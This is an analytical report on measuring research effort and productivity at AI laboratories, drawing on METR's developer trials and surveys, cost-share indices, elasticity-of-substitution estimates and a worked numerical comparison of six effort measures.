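The most direct evidence comes from randomized trials. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks on their own software projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, a speed-up of 0.84, so 100 such developers using AI would count as 84 working without it. On average, the developers thought AI was saving them about a fifth of their time, an error of about 40 percentage points.

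The tools tested in that trial are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, a speed-up of 1.22. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, a speed-up of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures a likely lower bound, because the developers who expected most from AI often refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Developers who ran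 several agents at once had trouble reporting their time, because they worked on something else while they waited.

Such a trial gets harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

### Asking people

Surveys avoid the problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about the speed and the value of their work, where value meant what they, their team or their managers would find valuable.

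The largest published self-report is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes its tests of the model. METR notes that the figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people.

Scientists outside AI companies have answered similar questions. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who had been given free access to ChatGPT by OpenAI, 251 of whom answered a survey.

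| Respondents | What the figure describes | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists (Codreanu and colleagues) | Time saved | Nearly 7 hours a week |
| Technical workers (METR) | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians of three questions) |
| Academics (Liao and colleagues) | Time the same work would take without AI | 1.9 times |
| Technical workers (METR) | Speed of work | 3 times (median) |
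| Anthropic staff (Cunningham and colleagues) | Productivity | About 4 times |

The two studies of scientists disagree more than the table suggests. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and AI saves seven, the same work would take 47 hours without it, a speed-up of about 1.2. A speed-up of 1.9 would mean AI saves 36 hours a week. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since OpenAI's participants had applied for expanded access and then opted into a survey about AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). The 1.9 is also an average over eight kinds of work, and the gains varied a good deal. The scientists estimated that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026).

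METR has reasons to doubt the survey answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the 40-point error in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

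Those extreme answers matter because the method counts a laboratory's effective researchers by summing everyone's speed-ups, which is the same as multiplying headcount by the mean. Surveys usually report the median. If nine of ten researchers report a speed-up of 1.5 and the other reports 20, multiplying headcount by the median gives 15 effective researchers, while using the mean gives 33.5. The mean is the right statistic if the answers are true, but here more than half of the total comes from one person's guess.

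### Faster tasks and faster research

Even an accurate speed-up on some tasks is not a speed-up of research. Suppose a project consists of tasks that all have to be done, and set the time it takes without AI at 1. AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster, so that part now takes a/s. The rest still takes 1 − a. The new total is 1 − a + a/s, and therefore:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

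If AI makes half of the work four times faster (a = 0.5, s = 4), the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, so it is 1.6 times faster. An analyst who multiplied 100 researchers by four would report 400 effective researchers instead of 160. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. To make the whole project four times faster, AI has to speed up at least three-quarters of the work.

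The unassisted share holds down the estimates in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which analyzes 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), gives some of the results. AI could take over between 27 and 52 percent of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38 percent. If those hours disappeared, the formula would give speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.1, with 1.6 at the median. In Anthropic's own model, the gain in output is 2.02 times in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science, near the top of that range. In a scenario where AI automates every step that isn't physical, output rises as much as 15- or 16-fold, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). By the formula, a 16-fold gain requires AI to take over about 94 percent of the hours. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios,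 not forecasts.

Checking AI's work takes time too. If checking adds a tenth of the original project time, the speed-up in the example becomes 1 ÷ 0.725, or about 1.4 instead of 1.6. This adjustment applies only if *s* doesn't already account for checking. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists spend substantial time verifying what AI produces, and about 45 percent of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said that checking and correcting AI's work limited its value.

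OpenAI's message records contain a rougher sign of the same burden. On average, scientists followed up on 31.8 percent of their requests. Liao and colleagues counted a follow-up when the next scientific message in the conversation, within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The formula needs a share of time, so this share of requests can't be used in it. The measure also counts a one-line question the same as a long correction, and it leaves out work that scientists don't mention to ChatGPT, such as rerunning an analysis.

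### What people do with the time they save

The formula also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. But researchers can use the hours AI frees up for something else, which changes both their effort and their survey answers.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on experiments, and their projects need equal amounts of each. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the usual week's work takes 25 hours, which leaves 15 free.

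| Use of the 15 hours | Week's work, in hours it would take without AI | Reported speed-up | Projects finished, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home early | 40 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Does more of both, in the same mix | 64 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Writes more code | 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The researcher who goes home early truthfully reports a speed-up of 1.6 but adds no effort. Multiplying headcount by the speed-up is therefore right only if people spend the time they save on more research. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists mostly do this.

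The researcher who only writes more code reports the largest speed-up but finishes no more projects than before, because the experiments can't keep up with the code. Something similar seems to be happening in science. The scientists in Google's survey described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and the study concludes that bottlenecks are moving to physical experiments and validation.

The same problem affects the most dramatic figure from an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Projects probably contain more code now, since engineers would otherwise be finishing eight times as many of them. Researchers at OpenAI were also contributing code faster, but OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of progress to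 rise as much as measures like this.

### Tasks that people do only because of AI

Some of the extra work is work that nobody would have done by hand. METR gives the example of an academic who now spends four hours a week, a tenth of their time, building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The other nine-tenths of the week is unchanged. This week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI, so the academic can report a speed-up of 3.9. But they would never have spent 120 hours on the website, and it may be worth little to their research.

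The calculation differs from the earlier formula because it starts from how people spend their time now. If *b* is the share of present working time that goes to tasks AI makes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up on present tasks = 1 − b + b × s

The two formulas agree when the mix of tasks hasn't changed. In the first example, coding took half of the working time before AI and now takes 0.125 ÷ 0.625 = 20 percent of it, and 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 is again 1.6. The formulas give different answers when people take on new tasks. The academic's old tasks are no faster than before, so the formula that uses time shares from before AI gives a speed-up of 1.0 and counts the website as worth nothing. The other formula values the website at the time it would have taken without AI. This is the same weakness as valuing log-checking at the time it took before AI or the time it takes now, and the true gain again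 lies somewhere in between.

Survey questions rarely specify which tasks they cover. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer about the tasks they do now, which would make their reported gains too high. In METR's own survey, the median gain in speed was 3x, while the median gains in value were 1.4x to 2x. We would expect this gap if people were filling their time with less important work, though METR had expected a wider one.

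### Which gains belong in research effort?

Reported speed-ups don't separate AI making a researcher's work faster, adding more work, and making the work more valuable. Only the added work should count as research effort.

Faster work adds effort only if people use the hours they save for research. Additional tasks of a given quality count as effort for the same reason that another employee's work does. Tasks that people do only because AI made them easy should count too, but for less than the hours they would have taken by hand.

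When AI makes a team's work more valuable, for example by helping it pick a more promising project, the team gets a better result from the same amount of work. That benefit should appear in idea output. An analyst who multiplies headcount by a reported gain in value is calculating effort from output, the mistake Jorgenson and Griliches warned about.

METR has good reason to prefer value to speed, because it wants to know how much AI raises each employee's contribution to AI progress, which is a question about output. For measuring research effort, the denominator of research productivity, OpenAI's wording is better in one respect, because it refers to how long the same amount of work would take at the same quality. But it still covers the tasks people do now, including the ones they added because of AI.

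METR comes close to asking about effort directly when it asks respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement. The answer is a number of researchers. METR expected these answers to be higher than those about how long equally valuable work would take one person, since several people who share a job lose time coordinating. It found no clear difference, so respondents may not have been thinking about hiring. METR suggests putting such questions to managers, who have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost.

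None of these figures measures how effort responds to more capable AI, a quantity Cunningham and colleagues need for their model.

### Comparing reports with progress

If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, one might expect its models to improve much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the models were improving faster. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

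Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

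A doubling of the pace of progress is consistent with a fourfold gain in effort. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, it raised the pace about 1.8-fold. With λ = 1, that takes 1.8 times the effort. With λ = 1/2, it takes 1.8², or about 3.2 times the effort, and more if ideas became harder to find in the meantime.

Speed-ups reported by staff also leave out research that agents do on their own. METR says that even a perfect measure of each employee's gain would miss this research, along with changes in how a company organizes its work. Suppose 100 researchers truthfully report a twofold speed-up, and their laboratory also runs agents that none of them directs. A count of 200 effective researchers omits those agents, but adding the task-equivalents of every agent would double-count the agents that researchers direct. To avoid both errors, the analyst would have to know which agents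 the researchers had in mind when they answered.

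## How can people, AI and equipment be combined in one measure?

A cost-share index tracks people, AI and equipment separately, then adds up their growth, weighting each input by its share of research spending. Unlike a headcount multiplied by a speed-up, it includes agents that nobody directs. Cunningham and colleagues write it for an AI company with three inputs:

growth of effort = s_L × g_L + s_E × g_E + s_K × g_K

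L is people, E is experimental compute and K is inference compute for research. Each s is an input's share of spending and each g is its growth rate. The hours researchers spend directing agents go in L and the compute agents use goes in K, so the index doesn't count any work twice.

Suppose a laboratory spends 40 percent of its budget on people, 50 percent on experiments and 10 percent on agents. In one year these inputs grow by 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0 log points, respectively. Weighted by budget share, effort grows by 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.58 log points, or 79 percent, while headcount grows by 22 percent. About a third of the growth in effort comes from agents, despite their small share of the budget.

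### Why spending shares can serve as weights

The right weight for an input is its elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises when the laboratory uses 1 percent more of that input. Nobody can observe elasticities directly, but Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's elasticity equals its share of spending under two conditions.

One condition is that the laboratory minimizes its costs. If the last dollar spent on chips added more effort than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could get more for the same money by moving a dollar from salaries to chips. A cost-minimizing laboratory has already made all such moves, so the price of each input is proportional to what one more unit of it adds:

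p_i = μ × m_i

Here p_i is the price of input i, m_i is the effort that one more unit adds, and μ is the cost of one more unit of effort, which is the same whichever input provides it. If the laboratory uses X_i units, it spends μ × m_i × X_i on that input. The μ cancels when we divide by total spending:

s_i = (m_i × X_i) ÷ (sum of m × X over all inputs)

The other condition is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles the effort. By Euler's theorem, the sum in the denominator then equals total effort, S. The share is therefore m_i × X_i ÷ S, which is the definition of the elasticity.

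Effort has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues can define it to have constant returns. Research teams do duplicate one another's work, but the exponent λ accounts for that in the next step, where effort produces ideas. Unlike constant returns, cost minimization is an assumption about how laboratories behave, and it can be false.

### Spending growth minus price growth

A company may know its budget better than its chip-hours. Total spending grows by the share-weighted growth of prices plus the share-weighted growth of quantities. The quantity part is the index, which gives a second way to calculate it:

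growth of effort = growth of spending − share-weighted growth of input prices

Wage-deflated spending uses the same formula but replaces the whole price term with wage growth, which causes its bias. Using an index of computer prices instead would cause a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose wages rise by 0.03 log points and the price of raw computing falls by 0.26, as in Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025, and a laboratory doubles its spending.

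| Deflator | Growth of effort |
|---|---|
| Wages | 1.9-fold |
| Blend for a laboratory with one-third of spending on computing | 2.1-fold |
| Blend for a laboratory with two-thirds of spending on computing | 2.4-fold |
| Price of computing | 2.6-fold |

Each blend fits only one of the two laboratories, and the right blend for a single laboratory changes whenever its budget shifts toward computing. A statistical agency therefore can't publish one research deflator that fits every AI company, and an outsider can't build one for a particular company without knowing how that company divides its budget.

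### Adjusting for better models

Inference compute is an incomplete count of AI labor because a better model does more with each operation. Cunningham and colleagues adjust for this with a formula for the number of effective AI researchers:

N = K × C^γ

C is the model's capability, and γ (gamma) sets how much extra computing a gain in capability is worth. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. C is defined so that each additional index point multiplies it by e, about 2.7. In log points, N therefore grows by the growth of K plus γ for each index point gained.

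They put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3 by combining two earlier findings. The first is a trade-off between training compute and inference compute, which a model uses to answer. A 2023 Epoch AI report by Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match the original if it uses 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly describes ten times more inference as often worth 3 to 10 times more training. The second finding is that C rises as training compute to the power of about 6.5. Ten times the training compute therefore multiplies C by about 10^6.5, and for this to be worth 10 to 100 times the inference compute, 6.5 × γ must lie between 1 and 2.

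One point on the index is then equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a laboratory that upgraded from 4.7 to 4.8 would increase its number of effective AI researchers by the same percentage without adding chips. The uncertainty compounds over longer periods. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which under the formula means 11 to about 120 times as many effective researchers per unit of computing.

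More recent data fit the trade-off, at least for one benchmark. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on difficult science questions. To match the larger model's score, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million, compared with 111,300). If token counts are used to measure computing, γ is about 0.18. It would be lower if the smaller model performs fewer operations per token, as smaller models generally do.

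But γ may not be constant. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Villalobos and Atkinson's warning that the trade-off varies considerably between techniques and domains. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* adds that the trade-off works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. The 16-point gain is equivalent to about 12 times the training compute, so it is probably within that span, but a comparison with a model from 2019 would be outside it.

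The formula also implies that enough copies of a weak model equal a strong one. Tadepalli rejects this for research as a whole but accepts a version of it within a single task, which he finds more palatable. In that version, doing the task very well and doing it adequately at low cost count as equivalent.

In the index, the effect of better models on total effort is proportional to agents' share of spending, s_K. Each point of capability raises total effort by γ × s_K. If agents account for 5 percent of spending and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, each point adds 0.75 to 1.5 percent.

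Researchers report larger gains than this. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over those 16 points, as the company's survey suggests, the gain was about 9 percent per point. For γ × s_K to reach 9 percent, inference would have to account for between 29 and 58 percent of research spending, far more than they think likely. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the gain in total effort is smaller than the gain on engineers' tasks because research also needs computing. The gap could also mean that agents are worth much more to the laboratory than it spends on them.

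### How effort came to triple each year

No AI company had published the three spending shares when Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026, but they estimated that research effort grows about threefold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues rounded both to three. If every input triples, effort also triples, whatever spending shares are used as weights.

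This works only if agents are a negligible part of spending. Cunningham and colleagues thought that assumption was reasonable partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents became common. They acknowledge that the 100-fold rise OpenAI reported in coding agents' share of research compute implies much faster growth in effort by 2026.

How much faster effort grows when agents are included depends on their share of research spending. If the computing used by OpenAI's agents grew about 170-fold in those six months and the company's other inputs kept tripling each year, effort would have grown 1.7-fold excluding agents, 1.8-fold if agents averaged 1 percent of research spending, and 2.2-fold if they averaged 5 percent. If agents' share rose 100-fold at a steady rate, an average of 5 percent would mean that they ended the period at nearly a quarter of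 spending.

Newer data would also change the figure for chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold. If a third of spending goes to people and the rest to experiments, replacing 3 with 2.6 for computing lowers the growth of effort to 2.7-fold. Using the 4.6-fold figure for inference instead would raise it again, by an amount that depends on the unknown share.

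Tadepalli also needs the growth rate of research effort for his model, and he uses staff growth alone, which is 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then idea output is constant, because it is measured as the growth rate of efficiency. Research productivity then falls by 67 percent a year if effort triples annually, or by 58 percent if effort grows at Tadepalli's rate.

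Cunningham and colleagues use the same numbers to calculate a different ratio, which they call the return to research. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of effort and get 1, which means efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. The return to research can stay at 1 while research productivity falls every year, so readers need to know which ratio a paper reports.

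### When the shares mislead

The index is exact only for small changes, and agents' share of spending has changed by large amounts. Suppose a laboratory's annualized spending on agents rises from $50,000 in January to $5.26 million in July, while its annualized spending on people and experiments stays at $99.95 million and prices do not change. Agents' share of spending rises from 0.05 to 5 percent, and the laboratory uses 105 times as much of their work.

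| Share used as the weight for agents | Growth of effort |
|---|---|
| January's | 0.2% |
| July's | 26% |
| Average of the two | 12% |
| Updated every month | 5.5% |

Prices were constant, so subtracting their growth from the growth of spending leaves 5.2 percent. Using the average of the first and last shares, a common practice in official statistics, gives more than twice that figure. Using monthly shares gives a result close to 5.2 percent, assuming that the use of agents grew at a steady rate. If the laboratory had used no agents in January, their growth rate would be infinite and the index could not include them until February.

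The shares also depend on how the company values its own computing. A chip-hour that agents use might cost the company $2, while customers would pay $5 for the output. Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Valuing Anthropic's internal agents at customers' prices would therefore at least double their cost, on average. If agents made up 5 percent of research spending at cost, doubling their value would raise their share to 9.5 percent.

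The right valuation depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. The true cost of running the company's agents is the revenue it gave up if it turned away customers to run them, but little more than the electricity if the chips would have stood idle overnight.

Laboratories may also fail to minimize costs. A company that can't get as many chips as it wants will spend less on them than their usefulness justifies. Suppose it divides its budget equally between people and chips, but the last dollar spent on chips adds twice as much effort as the last dollar spent on people. The correct weights are then one-third for people and two-thirds for chips. If people grow by 0.2 log points and chips by 1.1, the index, which weights them equally, gives 0.65 instead of 0.80.

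Erdil and colleagues note that doubling spending in a field may not double the real input when spending is already large, because the extra demand raises prices. They also cite an argument that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, which deflating spending by wages can fail to account for.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that budget shares remain informative when companies make mistakes, because a budget reflects what the company believes each input is worth. That defense is reasonable for salaries and chips, which companies have long budgeted for, but weaker for agents, since laboratories are still learning what to use them for.

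A sudden change in the growth of research effort distorts the measured return to research, though not the effort index itself. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of effort gives the true return only on a balanced growth path, where algorithmic efficiency improves at a constant rate. If effort has long grown by 1.1 log points a year and its growth suddenly doubles to 2.2, algorithmic progress takes time to respond, so the measured return immediately halves even though the true return has not changed.

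### How easily can one input replace another?

The index treats 1 percent more AI work as equally useful whether the laboratory has little of it or a great deal, until someone updates the shares. For a 100-fold increase, we need to know how well AI work substitutes for the other inputs. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and usually assume that it is constant:

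S = [v × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − v) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is AI work and L is people's work, both set to 1 in the first year. v is AI's share of spending in that year. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. If σ is 1, the function reduces to K^v × L^(1−v), which is the cost-share index with constant weights.

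The example of the laboratory that expanded its log-checking shows how much the combined measure depends on σ. Checking began as a tenth of all work and grew 100-fold, while people's other work stayed the same and idea output rose by 50 percent.

| σ | Effort, compared with before | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 10.9 | −86% |
| 2 | 3.6 | −58% |
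| 1 | 1.6 | −5% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | +35% |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | +50% |

Several of the simpler counts turn out to be extreme cases of this function. Adding agents' task-equivalents to human hours assumes perfect substitutes. Counting only people gives the same answer as perfect complements when people are the scarce input. (At σ = 1, effort rises by 58 percent, more than the 46 percent calculated for this laboratory before, because here additional checking also makes the general research more productive.)

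An analyst who has current spending shares doesn't need to know σ, because the shares already reflect it. After the 100-fold rise, a cost-minimizing laboratory would devote 53 percent of its spending to AI if σ were 2, 10 percent if it were 1, and 0.1 percent if it were 0.5. The value of σ matters when the shares are old or secret, as they are for AI companies.

It might seem that the rising share of computing used by agents proves that σ is above 1. But the share would also rise if AI became able to do more kinds of work. In Tadepalli's model, AI and people are perfect substitutes on any task AI can do, while the tasks themselves are complements. The weights in his function depend on α, the share of tasks AI can do, so they shift toward computing as models improve. However cheap computing becomes, research capacity can't exceed this ceiling:

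ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do half of all tasks (α = 0.5), Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, gives the sixfold limit on research capacity. The limit would be 2 times what people could achieve alone if σ were 0, and 59 times if σ were 0.83, the top of his range. If AI could do three-quarters of all tasks, the limit at σ = 0.61 would rise from 6 to 35 times. He takes 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. Other such models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in general, not on observations of AI research.

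### One set of laboratories, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt to estimate σ between people and experimental compute in AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assumed that AI did no research labor in those years, so their estimate doesn't measure how well AI agents replace people.

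Their method starts from how a cost-minimizing laboratory responds to prices:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of computing and the laboratory responds by doubling its computing per employee, σ is 1 and the spending shares don't change. If it quadruples its computing per employee, σ is 2. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the laboratories increased their computing per employee by an even larger factor. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes people and computing strong substitutes.

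Whitfill and Wu then considered that a researcher may need experiments close in size to the best current models, not just a certain number of operations. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of an operation fell. The estimate of σ became −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make people and experiments perfect complements.

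Suppose a laboratory divides its spending equally between labor and experimental compute, then gets ten times as much labor with the same compute. Its research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 2.58, and doesn't rise at all if σ is 0.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that version fits the data so closely, with an R² of 0.98. Other inputs are also rough, since the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from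 job postings and salary websites.

The first estimate is more sensitive to these choices than the second:

| Data used | σ, operations | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All (main estimates) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, while their main estimate is above it. With a standard error of 0.10, 0.89 is also close enough to 1 that a cost-share index with constant weights would be a fair approximation.

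Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and propose that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would double progress, the inputs are strong complements. If doubling each alone would achieve half that gain, they are close to perfect substitutes.

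### Research capital in the United States

Economists have much longer records for research in the whole American economy. Growiec and colleagues estimated an idea production function with both people and research capital for 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure ideas. They built the capital stock year by year, adding new investment in research and development and subtracting 15 percent for depreciation. Their estimate of σ is 0.7 to 0.8, which is statistically distinguishable from 1, so people and research capital are complements.

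Growiec and colleagues also found that the productivity of all inputs combined moved in waves around a constant average. It fell until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 as laboratories adopted computers and the internet, and then began to fall again. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find in themselves, but that finding them takes more sophisticated equipment and there hasn't been enough of it.

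The estimates show a shortage of research capital only after adjusting for how useful each input was. Before the adjustment, capital grew 3.4 percent a year and the number of researchers grew 2.1 percent. But a researcher's estimated productivity rose 1.1 percent a year, while that of a unit of capital fell by an average of 1.3 to 1.6 percent, so adjusted capital grew about 2 percent a year and adjusted labor 3.2 percent. The capital stock is also a loose measure of equipment, because investment in research and development, as recorded in the national accounts, includes researchers' pay.

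A cost-share index suggests that Growiec and colleagues' conclusion depends more on the choice of output than on the addition of capital. They had no reliable data on spending shares in research, so they gave capital a weight of one-third, its typical share of income in the wider economy. With that weight, effort grew 2.5 percent a year.

| Measure of idea output | Productivity growth, people only | Productivity growth, people and capital |
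|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 1.1% a year | 0.7% a year |
| Patent applications relative to patents in force | −1.3% a year | −1.7% a year |

Adding capital lowers productivity growth by about 0.4 percentage points in both rows. Dividing new patents by the existing stock, which is closer to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, lowers it by 2.4 points, so productivity falls instead of rising. When Growiec and colleagues instead used total factor productivity growth as the output, they found that researcher productivity fell by 2.5 percent a year and capital productivity by about 3 percent. Their estimate of σ changed much less, to about 0.6.

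## How far do the measures disagree about the same laboratory?

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers, who cost $1,000 a day each, and also buys AI services. One unit of AI services is a task that would take a researcher a tenth of a day. From one year to the next, the price of a unit falls from $100 to $10, and the laboratory goes from buying 100 units a day to buying 10,000. Staff and pay stay the same, and idea output rises by half.

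| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 100 | 1.0-fold |
| Spending on researchers, per day | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1.0-fold |
| Units of AI services, per day | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| Spending on AI services, per day | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10-fold |
| Total spending, per day | $110,000 | $200,000 | 1.82-fold |
| Idea output (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 150 | 1.5-fold |

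These changes are large but plausible. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Korinek and McKelvey more recently estimated a 16-fold fall in one year. The median user in OpenAI's research department increased their token use 56-fold in seven months.

### Six counts of effort

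Even with all the data in the table, an analyst can choose among at least six measures of effort. Dividing 1.5 by the factor by which effort grew gives the change in research productivity, and a result above 1 means productivity rose.

| Measure of effort | Calculation | Growth of effort | Research productivity, compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.0-fold | 1.5 |
| Wage-deflated spending | 200 ÷ 110 | 1.82-fold | 0.83 |
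| All inputs at new prices | $200,000 ÷ $101,000 | 1.98-fold | 0.76 |
| Cost-share index, average shares | 100^0.295 | 3.9-fold | 0.38 |
| Task-equivalents (old prices) | 1,100 ÷ 110 | 10-fold | 0.15 |
| AI units alone | 10,000 ÷ 100 | 100-fold | 0.015 |

Headcount doesn't change, so the whole gain in ideas appears as higher research productivity. This is the right figure for a manager who wants to know how much each employee achieves with the tools available, and for an economist who asks whether a fixed number of people can sustain progress.

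To calculate wage-deflated spending, the analyst divides each year's budget by $1,000, which gives 110 effective researchers and then 200. Because pay is constant in this example, effort grows as fast as spending. A productivity figure of 0.83 therefore means that the average idea costs 21 percent more than it did, which matters to a funder with other uses for the money.

The new-price measure values the first year's inputs at today's prices. The 100 units of AI would cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, so the old laboratory would cost $101,000 a day to run, compared with $200,000 for the present one. This comparison is useful to a budget officer deciding whether to go back to last year's scale.

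Task-equivalents measure AI's work by the time people would have needed to do it, which is 10 researcher-days in the first year and 1,000 in the second. Adding the 100 researchers (and ignoring supervision time) gives 110 and then 1,100. A laboratory without AI would need that many people to complete the same tasks. Using old prices gives the same answer here, because in the first year a unit of AI cost the same as a tenth of a researcher's day.

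The cost-share index weights the growth of each kind of work by its average share of spending. AI's share was 9.1 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the second, for an average of 29.5 percent. The 100-fold rise in AI work is 4.61 log points, and 0.295 × 4.61 = 1.36. The number of people is constant, so total effort grows by 1.36 log points, or 3.9-fold. An economist who asks whether ideas have become harder to find needs a measure like this one, which is meant to weight each kind of work by what it contributes.

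Counting only AI units leaves out the staff, just as headcount leaves out the AI. The count could help someone plan how many chips to buy, but the figure of 0.015 means only that the laboratory uses far more AI per idea.

With the assumed gain in ideas, only headcount shows a rise in research productivity. If idea output had doubled, wage-deflated spending and the new-price measure would also show rises, of 10 percent and 1 percent. Those two measures would also show rises with the original gain if we allowed for duplicated work. If λ is 1/2 and idea output rises by half, research productivity rises on any measure where effort grows by a factor of less than 2.25 (1.5 squared).

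### Narrowing the range

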